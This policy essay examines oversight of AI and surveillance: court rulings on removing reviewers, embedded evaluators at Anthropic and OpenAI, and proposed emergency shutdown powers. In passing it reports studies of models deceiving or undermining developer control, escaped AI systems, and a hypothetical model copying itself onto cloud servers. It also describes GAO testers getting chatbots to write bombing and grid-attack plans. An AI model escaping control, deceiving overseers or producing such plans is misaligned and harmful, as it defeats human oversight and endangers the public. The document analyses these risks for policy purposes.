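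Independent review can help to change the law. In 2014, after Edward Snowden's leaks, Parliament asked David Anderson, Britain's independent reviewer of terrorism legislation, to examine the government's surveillance powers. In 2015 he recommended that a single new law replace a confusing set of old ones, and that judges instead of ministers approve interception warrants. Parliament followed the first recommendation in the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 but only partly adopted the second. A minister still signs each warrant, but a judicial commissioner must also approve it.

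In January 2014 the American board voted three to two that Section 215 did not authorise the NSA's bulk collection of phone records. It also reported finding no case involving a threat to the United States in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counter-terrorism investigation. Congress ended the programme the following year. The board's report was one of several causes. A panel of presidential advisers had already criticised the collection, an appeals court ruled against it in May 2015, and Section 215 was about to expire. But the board had checked the government's claims of success against classified files, which critics outside government could not do.

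### The board loses its members

On 21 January 2025, the day after President Trump's second inauguration, the White House personnel office emailed Democratic members of the board to ask them to resign within two days. They refused, and Trump dismissed them. Nextgov/FCW's *Judge overturns firing of Democrats on intelligence and privacy oversight body* (2025) reports that he dismissed three, and that two of them, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, sued. A fourth seat was already vacant, so the board had one member left. It needs three for a quorum, so it could no longer vote to publish a study like the one on phone records.

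In May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled that the dismissals were illegal. Although the statute does not mention removal, he held that the president needed a good reason to remove members. Otherwise, he wrote, the board would be "beholden to the very authority it is supposed to oversee" (The Record, *Firings of intelligence oversight board members were illegal, judge rules*). The D.C. Circuit suspended his order on 1 July (*LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025). In October it put the appeal on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar dispute (Bloomberg Law, *Appeal of Trump’s Privacy-Board Firings Put on Hold by D.C. Cir*, 2025). A case summary written before the Supreme Court's decision lists the lawsuit as ongoing (Al-Mateen, Shuchart and colleagues, *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*, 2025).

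Because of the delay, Felten can't return to his seat even if he wins now. In May, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) allowed him to serve until 29 January 2026 at the latest, because his term had already expired. LeBlanc's term runs until January 2028, so a victory could still put him back on the board.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

In a similar dispute, Trump dismissed Federal Trade Commission (FTC) commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in March 2025 because her service did not fit his administration's priorities, although the law allowed a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court held by 6 votes to 3 in *Trump v. Slaughter* that this protection was unconstitutional. The decision overruled *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), on which Congress had relied to create agencies that presidents could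 not control.

Chief Justice John Roberts's majority opinion treats presidential control as a form of accountability.

1. The Constitution gives executive power to one person, the president, whom voters choose.
2. Nobody can carry out the laws alone, so officers do it on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer for what officers do only if the president can dismiss them.
4. If officers are beyond the president's control, voters cannot tell whom to blame for a bad decision, or whom to remove.

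Roberts writes in the opinion, quoting an earlier case, that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability." He adds that agencies insulated from the president are still subject to politics, because they tend to become more subservient to Congress.

The argument that a president should be able to dismiss officials so that voters know whom to blame is a good one for an agency that writes rules and fines companies. Under Bovens's definition of accountability, an FTC commissioner is an actor who exercises power and ought to answer to someone. A reviewer such as the oversight board instead gives a forum, such as Congress, the facts it needs to judge the president's officials. If the president can dismiss the reviewer for an unwelcome finding, voters may know whom to blame but will not know what for. The argument is also weaker for secret programmes, since voters can't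 punish what they never learn about, and weaker still in a president's last term.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, argued that 140 years of political practice supported Congress's power to limit dismissals. The law firm Paul, Weiss summarises the dissent and the companion case, *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day. In *Cook*, the Court refused by 5 votes to 4 to let Trump remove Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, while her lawsuit continued. He had accused her of possible false statements on mortgage documents. The Court held that "cause" means unfitness for the office, and that she was entitled to some explanation of the evidence and a chance to respond by a set deadline.

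The Federal Reserve kept its protection because the First and Second Banks of the United States, founded in 1791 and 1816, had also operated outside full presidential control. An AI reviewer has no such precedent. Its supporters could argue that testing AI, like setting interest rates, should be free of political interference, but the Court's reasoning depended on history as well as the nature of the work.

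### What is left for a federal AI reviewer

Suppose Congress created a body to review how the NSA decides which models are "covered frontier models" and to order the agency to correct mistakes. After *Slaughter*, Congress almost certainly can't protect the head of that body from dismissal by the president, because giving binding orders to carry out a law is executive power. The same applies to an agency that licenses models, writes safety rules or fines developers. Congress can still set a term of office, but the president can cut it short.

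The Court left more room for bodies that only investigate and report. Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions, and distinguished powers "of an investigative and informative nature". According to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the opinion leaves open whether agencies of the legislative branch fall outside the rule. The oversight board is a borderline case. It enforces nothing, which helps LeBlanc, but Congress placed it in the executive branch and also told it to advise the president.

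The safest place for an AI reviewer is therefore Congress itself. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending and programmes, already works this way. Its head serves a 15-year term and cannot be dismissed by the president. A similar office for AI could employ experts with security clearances, inspect the NSA's classified test, report fully to the intelligence committees and publish a summary. It could not order changes, and the statute creating it would have to spell out its right to the files, since security agencies seldom volunteer them.

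Judges can give orders, and no president can dismiss a federal judge with life tenure. Congress could let a developer contest its designation before judges who can read secret evidence, as those on the court that supervises Section 702 can. But someone has to bring the case, and a company that needs officials' goodwill for its next launch may accept a wrong designation rather than sue. An organisation left off the list of trusted partners might have no right to sue unless Congress gave it one.

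Special prosecutors look much less secure. *A President Unbound*, a California Law Review article, describes a 1988 case in which the Court upheld a law that let an independent counsel investigate the president's senior officials and protected the counsel from being fired without good cause. That ruling relied on *Humphrey's Executor*, so it may not survive.

States can also create reviewers, because *Slaughter* concerns the federal executive. A state body could demand documents from developers, but it would have no access to federal secrets, and Congress could override state AI laws.

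The ruling also creates a risk for legislators who give an AI agency sweeping powers only because it would be independent. When the Court finds a protection against dismissal unconstitutional, it has usually struck out that protection and left the agency's other powers in force, though Paul, Weiss points out that it did not decide that question for the FTC. The same powers could therefore end up under the president's direct control. Justice Neil Gorsuch asked in a concurring opinion whether Congress would have handed over so much authority if it had foreseen this. Legislators can guard against the risk by writing into the law that the agency's powers lapse if a court removes its independence.

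To discourage dismissals, a statute could similarly suspend the NSA's power to designate models whenever the reviewer's office has been vacant for, say, 60 days. The president could still dismiss the reviewer, but would then have to nominate a successor promptly to keep the power. A president might challenge this as an indirect limit on dismissal, and no court has yet ruled on such a clause for AI. There is also a real danger that the Senate would stall on a nominee while the country needed the power. Appointing an acting reviewer from a list agreed in advance would reduce that danger.

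### METR inside Anthropic

By late 2026 most outside review of frontier AI was private, and it examined the companies rather than the government. The most ambitious arrangement involves METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would receive employee-like access and publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto the results, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access. Anthropic also set standards for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess.

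An assessment that METR started in August shows how such access works. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff for just over eleven weeks, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The staff held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

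Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, a plausible concern that a safety reviewer might share. METR could state its main conclusions freely, disclose the redactions and explain which findings depended on the missing material. Readers therefore know how much they are taking on trust, but they can't check the reasoning.

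Even so, the access changed what the public knows. Anthropic's August risk report stated that AI was making its research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two "seems plausible". METR, which saw both versions, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

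METR has also influenced the company's wording. It had found the evidence in part of Anthropic's February risk report inadequate, and it expected the company to change the public version in line with METR's updated review (METR, 2026). This influence came through publicity and persuasion, and nothing in these arrangements would have let METR delay a model.

### OpenAI's assessors and the White House accord

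In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised outside evaluators employee-level access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot that followed in November as much more restrictive than the promise. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) and covers conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the handling of disputes.

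Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the review in unusual detail. Transluce staff will spend six weeks studying how well OpenAI's internal tests catch deception and similar behaviour in models. Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment. OpenAI must approve each team member and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce can publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused.

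OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and Transluce cannot publish anything about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a serious gap, because the most capable models are often internal. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings, so a body with authority over the company will at least see them.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer study in which six people will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine OpenAI's control over them. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which OpenAI may not demand redactions merely because a finding is unfavourable. But Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it separately. If an employee discloses a problem for which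 there is no other evidence, the public could therefore never learn of it.

The four arrangements differ in how independent they are. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work, though he thinks the work is useful. He also repeats a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which is some evidence that it values its independence. He thinks the programme plausibly meets OpenAI's commitments under the White House accord but not Altman's promise.

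Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump on 29 September 2026. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. In December a White House task force met the six companies and set a deadline for hiring outside auditors (The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the deadline as 31 December, with standards for internal controls and reviews by their boards to follow in January. On this timetable, the companies will hire auditors before agreeing on standards for the controls those auditors will examine.

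The private arrangements score as follows on the six parts of independence. The auditors' scores are provisional because no auditor had started work under the December timetable.

| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI | Auditors under the accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | Weak: Anthropic chose METR | Weak: OpenAI chose all four and approves Transluce's staff | Weak: each company hires its own |
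| Dismissal | Weak: no law stops Anthropic from ending the arrangement | Weak: short pilots that OpenAI need not renew | Weak: no legal bar to replacing an auditor |
| Budget | Fairly strong: no payment for the November assessment, but free use of models | Fairly strong for Transluce: no payment, but free computing | Weak if the audited company pays |
| Secret material | Strong: access like an employee's | Partial: OpenAI decides | Unsettled |
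| Publication | Partial: Anthropic can redact, but METR can disclose this | Partial: similar redactions, and a ban on Transluce's results for internal models | Unsettled |
| Power to compel change | None | None, but Transluce can go to a board committee | None in the voluntary accord |

### Who should pay

Refusing a company's money removes an obvious conflict of interest, but a nonprofit that lives on donations can review only a few companies. Accenture, a consulting firm, has more money but also a conflict of interest, because it helps businesses adopt AI and profits if customers trust the models. In September, it and Anthropic announced that each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluating frontier AI. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation and no standard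 for what evaluators may see.

Company auditing offers a precedent. For decades American companies chose and paid their own auditors, many of which also sold them profitable consulting services. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress put independent directors in charge of hiring auditors, banned many of those services and created a board to inspect audit firms. Companies still pay their auditors. The reform depended on taking the choice of auditor away from the managers under scrutiny and having someone else check the auditor's work.

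The accord could copy this by letting board committees appoint the auditors and barring auditors from selling AI services to the companies they audit. A stronger version would charge every large developer a fee, pool the money and let a separate body assign the auditors. Banks already pay fees that fund one of their federal supervisors. The rules would need to stop a developer from cutting its contribution after a bad report, and give new evaluators a chance to enter the field. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and with so few reviewers, one group's mistakes could affect the whole industry.

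### Do reviewers lend legitimacy to powers they cannot stop?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom governments place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't expel its supervisors. Gyges adds that METR is too small and too close to the company, quoting METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. Gyges considers the arrangement worse than useless because it will lead people to believe that somebody is in control.

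Approval from a respected outsider can help a power to survive. In 2016 Anderson reviewed the four bulk surveillance powers in the bill that became the Investigatory Powers Act. He found a proven operational case for three of them, and ministers used his verdict to defend the bill in Parliament. The American board's July 2014 study of Section 702 judged the core of the programme lawful and valuable, and the programme's supporters cited the study for years.

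But the same board had condemned the phone-records programme six months earlier. Approval tells people something when the reviewer could have publicly refused it, and a power that deserves support ought to gain from an honest review. The objection is strongest where a reviewer can't publish a refusal, or where a refusal has no consequences. METR does better on publication than its critics suggest, since it openly disagreed with Anthropic about the warning threshold and disclosed the redactions. It does much worse on consequences, because Anthropic remained free to reject its view.

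Reviewers can also do harm if politicians treat their presence as a substitute for law. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that Vice President JD Vance presented the accord as working with AI companies instead of regulating them. That is good evidence that officials use voluntary review as an argument against binding rules. Their position may change, as Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving the framework legal force.

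A modest law could make the objection much weaker. It could require each large developer to admit a qualified reviewer and to answer serious criticisms in public within 30 days, and forbid developers to end a review because of its findings. Congress or a public agency with authority to act would receive an unredacted copy of the review. The reviewer would still only advise, so no unelected evaluator would decide which models people may use, but developers could no longer ignore serious criticism without responding publicly.

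None of this would check the government's own power over AI. METR can examine Anthropic's models, but it has no right to see the NSA's classified threshold or the evidence behind a Commerce Department letter. The accord likewise commits companies, but not officials, to outside audits. Developers therefore face more outside scrutiny than the officials who can restrict their products. Since *Slaughter*, review of those officials would have to come mainly from Congress or the courts.

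## Proposed emergency powers over frontier AI

In late 2026, American officials could hold back a frontier model only by asking its developer to wait or by stretching export law, as the Commerce Department did with Fable. Several members of Congress and one governor now want a dedicated power to stop a dangerous model immediately. None of their proposals was law in early December, so the drafters can still settle the questions that older emergency powers left open.

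### What the proposals would allow

On 18 November, Governor Gavin Newsom of California published recommendations that a state agency had prepared with four outside experts and the state's emergency services office. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. Companies would have to prepare verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The state could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

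In 2024 Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required large developers to be able to shut down their models. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, reports that he revived the idea in September amid alarm over AI systems that had escaped control. The new version goes further because the state could order a shutdown itself.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on outside audits of AI companies, urged Newsom to act sooner by calling a special session or using his existing authority. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, praised the full report for its detailed guidance on shutdown powers. He described its provision on recursive self-improvement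 as a ban, while Newsom's office calls it a power to cap. A power to cap would let officials choose how much automated research a company may do, whereas a ban written by the legislature would leave them little to decide.

In Congress, the Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and the Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs describes a targeted authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger". The sponsors also promise due process, civil penalties and freedom for states to go further. Targeted News Service reported that they released draft text on 2 December.

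*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls that draft the strongest of three federal bills. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them, and the commerce secretary could block a release. CAISI, the federal AI testing centre, could require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and to keep people in charge of research. In effect, CAISI could ban fully automated AI research.

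Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is milder. It would also create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, but it would leave testing to independent organisations and set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model's release. Hashim and colleagues think this would put the administration's current practice into law. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws.

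On 2 December Senator Bernie Sanders told the Senate that AI "is a national emergency". Only the president can declare one under the National Emergencies Act, so the speech did not change the law. *Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency* (Gioino, 2026) compares the speech to loudly declaring bankruptcy in a crowded office. Sanders and Representative Greg Casar wrote the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. The bill has been in a Senate committee since September. Democrats won both chambers in November, and Sanders plans to reintroduce the bill when the new Congress meets.

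Sanders made a securitizing move that his audience has not yet accepted, but his remedy is an ordinary statute. Although drastic, a ban that Congress debated and passed would give officials less discretion than a shutdown power does. Someone would still have to judge which systems count as superintelligence, and that judgment could be broad.

### Europe's version without an emergency

The European Union can already take an AI model off the market without an emergency. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and then, under Article 93, ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall one. A company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company has at least ten working days to reply before the Commission decides, unless the matter is urgent, and it can challenge the decision in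 the EU's courts.

A power granted by ordinary law can still be broad. The Commission can ask a company to reduce a risk only if its evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The article sets no such condition for withdrawing a model, which need only be necessary and appropriate. The power also has no end date. The ordinary route gives Europe a procedure and a court that operate all the time, so nobody has to create them in a crisis. But it is slower, because a fine does not shut down a model.

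### Eight questions for an emergency power

Older emergency powers had specific flaws. The trigger for Weimar Germany's powers was vague, French officials could use theirs against people unconnected with the danger, and American emergencies seldom end. Eight questions help identify such flaws in any draft law: what danger justifies the power, what triggers it, who decides, how far an order reaches, how long it lasts, who renews it, who reviews it, and what happens to someone wrongly affected.

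The table applies them to California's recommendations and two federal bills, with the EU's power for comparison. "Open" means there is no answer in the governor's release, the sponsors' release or Hashim and colleagues' comparison. The full California report and the bills may contain some of the answers.

| Question | California recommendations | SAFE AI Act | Revised FRONTIER Act | EU AI Act, Article 93 |
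|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated danger | Escaped models, self-improving AI, catastrophe | Threats to public safety, infrastructure and national security | Dangerous advanced models | Mainly systemic risk in the EU |
| Trigger | "An emergency"; definition open | "Serious and immediate danger"; evidence required is open | A model judged dangerous; test open | Necessary and appropriate |
| Decision-maker | The state; which office is open | Commerce secretary | New Commerce regulator | European Commission |
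| Scope | One model, plus a cap on self-improving AI | One model, plus limits on growth in capabilities | One model | One model, across the EU |
| Duration | Open | Open | Open | No limit |
| Renewal | Open | Open | Open | Not needed |
| Reviewer | Open | "Due process"; which body is open | Open | EU courts |
| Remedy for error | Open | Open | Open | Hearing, usually beforehand; a court can annul the decision |

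Sponsors have described the danger and the power much more clearly than how the power would end. This may not be deliberate, since press releases rarely cover appeal procedures. But Congress has found it very hard since 1983 to add an end date to the National Emergencies Act, so the drafters of these bills should include one from the start.

The trigger for emergency powers also needs work. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, an article for company risk officers, points out that a law can authorise a shutdown in one sentence. It is harder to ensure that people know what evidence is enough to justify a shutdown, who may act, and whether anyone has tested the procedure.

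None of the American proposals describes AI as a threat to democracy. Newsom's office warns of losing human control over AI development, and Sanders spoke of threats to the economy and millions of jobs. Protecting jobs is a poor reason for an emergency power, because a shutdown of a few days cannot protect anyone's job and one that lasts for years is no longer an emergency measure.

### A shutdown order from alarm to expiry

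To see where the gaps would matter, suppose California has passed a shutdown law without filling any of them, and a company runs a coding model that 40,000 businesses use, including some hospitals.

If an AI company finds that copies of an unreleased model have left a test and are running on rented cloud computers, it must decide how serious the incident is. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to report any incident that poses an "imminent risk of death or serious physical injury" within 24 hours (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*). The law allows 15 days for other serious incidents. What the state learns, and when, therefore depends on how the company classifies its own accident.

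The company chooses caution and reports on Tuesday. An official then has only the company's account. The obvious order, to shut down the company's AI, would cut off 40,000 businesses and leave the escaped copies running, because the public product runs on an older model that had no part in the escape. The useful order would go to the cloud provider, but an official who could act only against developers could not give it. One with a vague mandate might order everything off to be safe.

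Suppose the official orders the company to shut everything down at noon. Engineers who have never rehearsed a full shutdown may miss some servers, and hospitals without a substitute may lose a system they rely on. If the company has published the model's weights, no order can shut down the copies people have already downloaded.

By Thursday the cloud provider has deleted the copies and an outside team has found no fault in the public product. If the law sets an end date for the order, the order now lapses unless the official can show a remaining danger. Otherwise, the company has to persuade the official who signed the order, who will be blamed if anything goes wrong after the model returns but not for waiting another week. The company then has a strong reason to offer concessions, as Anthropic did in June, and these may outlast the order. An expiry date should therefore also end any conditions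 that officials obtained under the order.

### How many alarms would be false?

Suppose officials check 50 frontier models every month, and each check has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. These figures are invented, but a 1% error rate would be good for such a difficult test. Officials could expect about six false alarms a year from 600 checks. The chance of at least one in any given month would be 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%.

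Suppose also that one of the 50 models becomes dangerous during the year, and that a check has a 90% chance of catching it. Officials would then expect 0.9 true alarms and six false ones, so only about 13% of alarms would be real. If officials ordered a shutdown after every alarm, most shutdowns would be mistakes, and companies and the public would soon stop believing the warnings.

A second team, with its own tests and the same error rates, could be required to confirm each alarm before anyone issues an order. The false alarms that get through would then fall from six a year to 0.06, or about one every 17 years, and about 93% of confirmed alarms would be real. But the second team would also miss a tenth of the real dangers referred to it, so the chance of catching the dangerous model would fall from 90% to 81%. A two-day second test would also let the dangerous model run for two more days.

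The improvement depends on the second team being independent. If it borrows the first team's questions or software, it will repeat many of the same mistakes. If it wrongly confirmed half of the first team's false alarms, three a year would remain. Few groups can test frontier models, so an independent second team may be hard to find.

An order could instead take effect at once and lapse after two days unless the second team confirmed it. The six false alarms would then interrupt service for a total of 12 days a year across six models, compared with 108 days if each shutdown lasted 18 days, as Fable's did. The order would stop a dangerous model immediately, although the second team might wrongly release it two days later. A third test could settle disagreements between the two teams. Acting before the second result is clearly better when a model is spreading through computer networks, but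 officials can usually wait two days if the worry is that a chatbot gives slightly too much help with chemistry.

If California and the Commerce Department both ran such checks and either could order a shutdown, false alarms would become more common, with about 12 a year across the 50 models. This could happen because the federal bills leave states free to go further. Congress could make use of the duplication by letting a state's test serve as the confirmation for a federal order.

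### Frazier, Kornbluh and the planners

In *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, Kevin Frazier (2026) of the Cato Institute argues that growing concern about catastrophic AI risks threatens to normalize the use of emergency powers by state and federal officials before any emergency occurs. Sanders's speech is a mild example, since he used the word "emergency" to urge Congress to pass a bill and pointed to harms that may be years away.

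The timetable of the SAFE AI Act better supports Frazier's argument. According to Hashim and colleagues, the commerce secretary would be able to issue emergency halting orders almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect only after 18 months. During that time a halting order would be the strongest binding tool available, so officials would be tempted to use it on problems that a safety standard or a fine should handle. By the time the ordinary rules took effect, companies and officials might be used to governing by emergency order. The sponsors do have a reason for this sequence, since an agency needs time to write standards and a dangerous model could appear before they are finished.

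Frazier's warning is less convincing as an argument for having no emergency power. When officials thought Fable was dangerous, they lacked a suitable law but acted anyway, using export controls with a private letter and a doubtful legal theory. A president could also turn to the Communications Act of 1934, which lets the president close wire communication facilities after proclaiming war or the threat of war. A narrow statute might give presidents fewer excuses to misuse older, broader ones, particularly if it expressly replaced them for AI.

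Karen Kornbluh, a former American ambassador to the OECD, argues in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (2026) that AI companies have shown they cannot police themselves and that government is too slow and weak to do it for them. She puts the annual budget of CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, at about $10 million, against the $2.1 billion the Food and Drug Administration spends overseeing drugs. Independent agencies, which Congress used to rely on, were already slow and prone to capture. The Supreme Court has since let the president dismiss the heads of most of them and told judges to stop deferring to agencies' reading of the law.

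Kornbluh mostly proposes ordinary legislation with deadlines. Congress would write specific duties into law, companies would have to prove that their models meet safety standards, and citizens and state attorneys general could sue to enforce the rules. She cites a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that would give technical, defence, intelligence and health agencies six months to define hazard levels for AI and the safeguards each level requires. She also cites a proposal by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran that would require the largest developers to keep a working off switch. This would reduce the harm from a runaway model without giving any official new power to order a shutdown.

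Her most original safeguard is a default rule, written into the statute, that would take effect automatically if an agency missed its deadline for writing a standard. Congress used this approach for hazardous waste. It is the opposite of a sunset clause, because a restriction begins if officials do nothing. Defaults protect the public from an agency that is lazy, captured or under political pressure, and they leave less room for favouritism because the same rule binds every company. But a default written years earlier could be badly wrong for the models in use by then, so companies would need a quick way to challenge it.

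Kornbluh's own examples of an emergency show how hard it is to write a trigger for emergency powers. She reports that investigators for the Government Accountability Office posed as attackers and got four chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok) to produce usable plans for bombing a target and attacking the power grid. Each plan took less than 12 hours. These results are alarming, but if they counted as a "serious and immediate danger", the commerce secretary could shut down four of the most widely used AI products in the country on the same day. Requiring stronger safeguards by a firm deadline would be a much better response. She includes California's shutdown order in her list of promising ideas but does not discuss when such an order should end or who should review it.

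Preparedness researchers agree with Kornbluh that the danger is real, but they focus on what governments and companies decide before anything goes wrong. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* defines loss of control as human oversight failing to constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with consequences that could be catastrophic. RAND considers such incidents increasingly plausible and recommends comprehensive emergency protocols. A plan could specify in advance, for example, who telephones the cloud provider. In the invented case, such a plan would have spared the official from improvising and the 40,000 businesses from losing their service.

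Some of the groundwork for emergency powers exists in ordinary duties that apply whether or not anyone declares an emergency. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Zhang and colleagues add that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sets a two-day limit for reporting incidents that seriously and irreversibly disrupt critical infrastructure, and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. New York allows 72 hours for safety incidents.

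China has gone furthest in treating AI as a matter for emergency planners. Its national emergency plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. Chinese emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Zhang and colleagues want to strengthen prevention and monitoring through frontier safety policies, in which a company commits in advance to the safeguards it will apply if its model crosses a threshold of dangerous ability. They compare these policies to fire-resistant building codes rather than fire escapes.

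Such thresholds are a good way to decide what triggers action, because the company and the regulator agree on them while they are calm. They do much less to settle how long the action lasts, how it is reviewed or how errors are handled. Emergency planning can also extend a government's reach. Zhang and colleagues note that China's existing rules mainly address content and security and that companies must show their chatbots uphold "core socialist values". If an emergency plan doesn't define an emergency narrowly, officials could use it against a chatbot that repeats forbidden political opinions. Zhang and colleagues limit their own proposal to catastrophes that cause at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which would exclude that use.

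Another objection is that a government with a ready-made power will use it more often, as Bjørnskov and Voigt's findings on natural disasters suggest. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the think tank Institute for Progress, partly answers this objection. It favours some preparation, partly because disruption from AI could cause a political backlash. Legislators will probably write a broader law after a disaster, so a narrow power with strict conditions may be less risky even if officials overuse it.

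### Minimum terms

A law could meet the main demands of all three camps if it addressed every row of the table. The framework from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) is the right starting point. Under it, the government would examine developers routinely, and emergency orders would be a residual power "subject to prompt judicial review". The terms below build on that framework. The numbers are suggestions, and a legislature might reasonably choose others.

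1. **Danger.** An order must name a specific model and a harm that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage, the scale that SB 53 already uses. Job losses, political speech and competition with other countries do not count.
2. **Trigger.** The official must have written evidence of an event or test result that appears on a published list. Where the details of a test would help hackers, the list can describe the ability in general terms.
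3. **Decision-maker.** One named official signs the order. Evaluators outside that official's department, using their own tests, must confirm the danger within 72 hours.
4. **Scope.** The official chooses the smallest step that removes the danger, such as ending a test, disabling one feature or directing a cloud provider to delete copies. A full shutdown is the last choice.
5. **Duration.** The order lapses after 72 hours without confirmation and after 14 days with it. Any promises that the company made to have it lifted lapse too, unless ordinary law requires them.
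6. **Renewal.** Only a judge can extend the order, by up to 30 days at a time and on new evidence. After 90 days the government must rely on ordinary law.
7. **Reviewer.** Within a week, a judge who can see secret evidence and has independent technical advisers hears the company and the customers who have lost service. The government publishes its reasons within a day and gives legislators the full file.
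8. **Remedy for error.** If the alarm was false, the government says so publicly and pays proven losses up to a fixed limit, from general funds and not from the agency's budget.

The power as a whole should expire after two years unless legislators renew it in a separate vote. It should also lapse if a court strikes down the independence of its overseers. Companies and officials should rehearse a shutdown every year, because a drill is the easiest way to find out that an off switch doesn't work.

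These terms have drawbacks. Compensation might make a nervous official hesitate to act, so the payment should not come out of the agency's own budget. A judge with a week to study a new model may defer to the government's experts, though the judge's own advisers would make that less likely. Fourteen days may be too short to repair a serious flaw, but the company would probably keep the model offline anyway, or the judge could grant an extension. Supporters of stronger control could fairly object that the threshold of 50 casualties excludes smaller harms, but fines, liability and ordinary safety standards can deal with those without suspending normal procedure.

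The 18-month gap in the SAFE AI Act needs a separate fix. Congress could let the first, broader halting power expire when the ordinary standards take effect, leaving only the residual power that ARI describes. The commerce secretary would then have a reason to finish the standards on time. If the department missed the deadline, one of Kornbluh's default rules could take effect instead, so that the secretary couldn't keep the broader power by delaying the standards.

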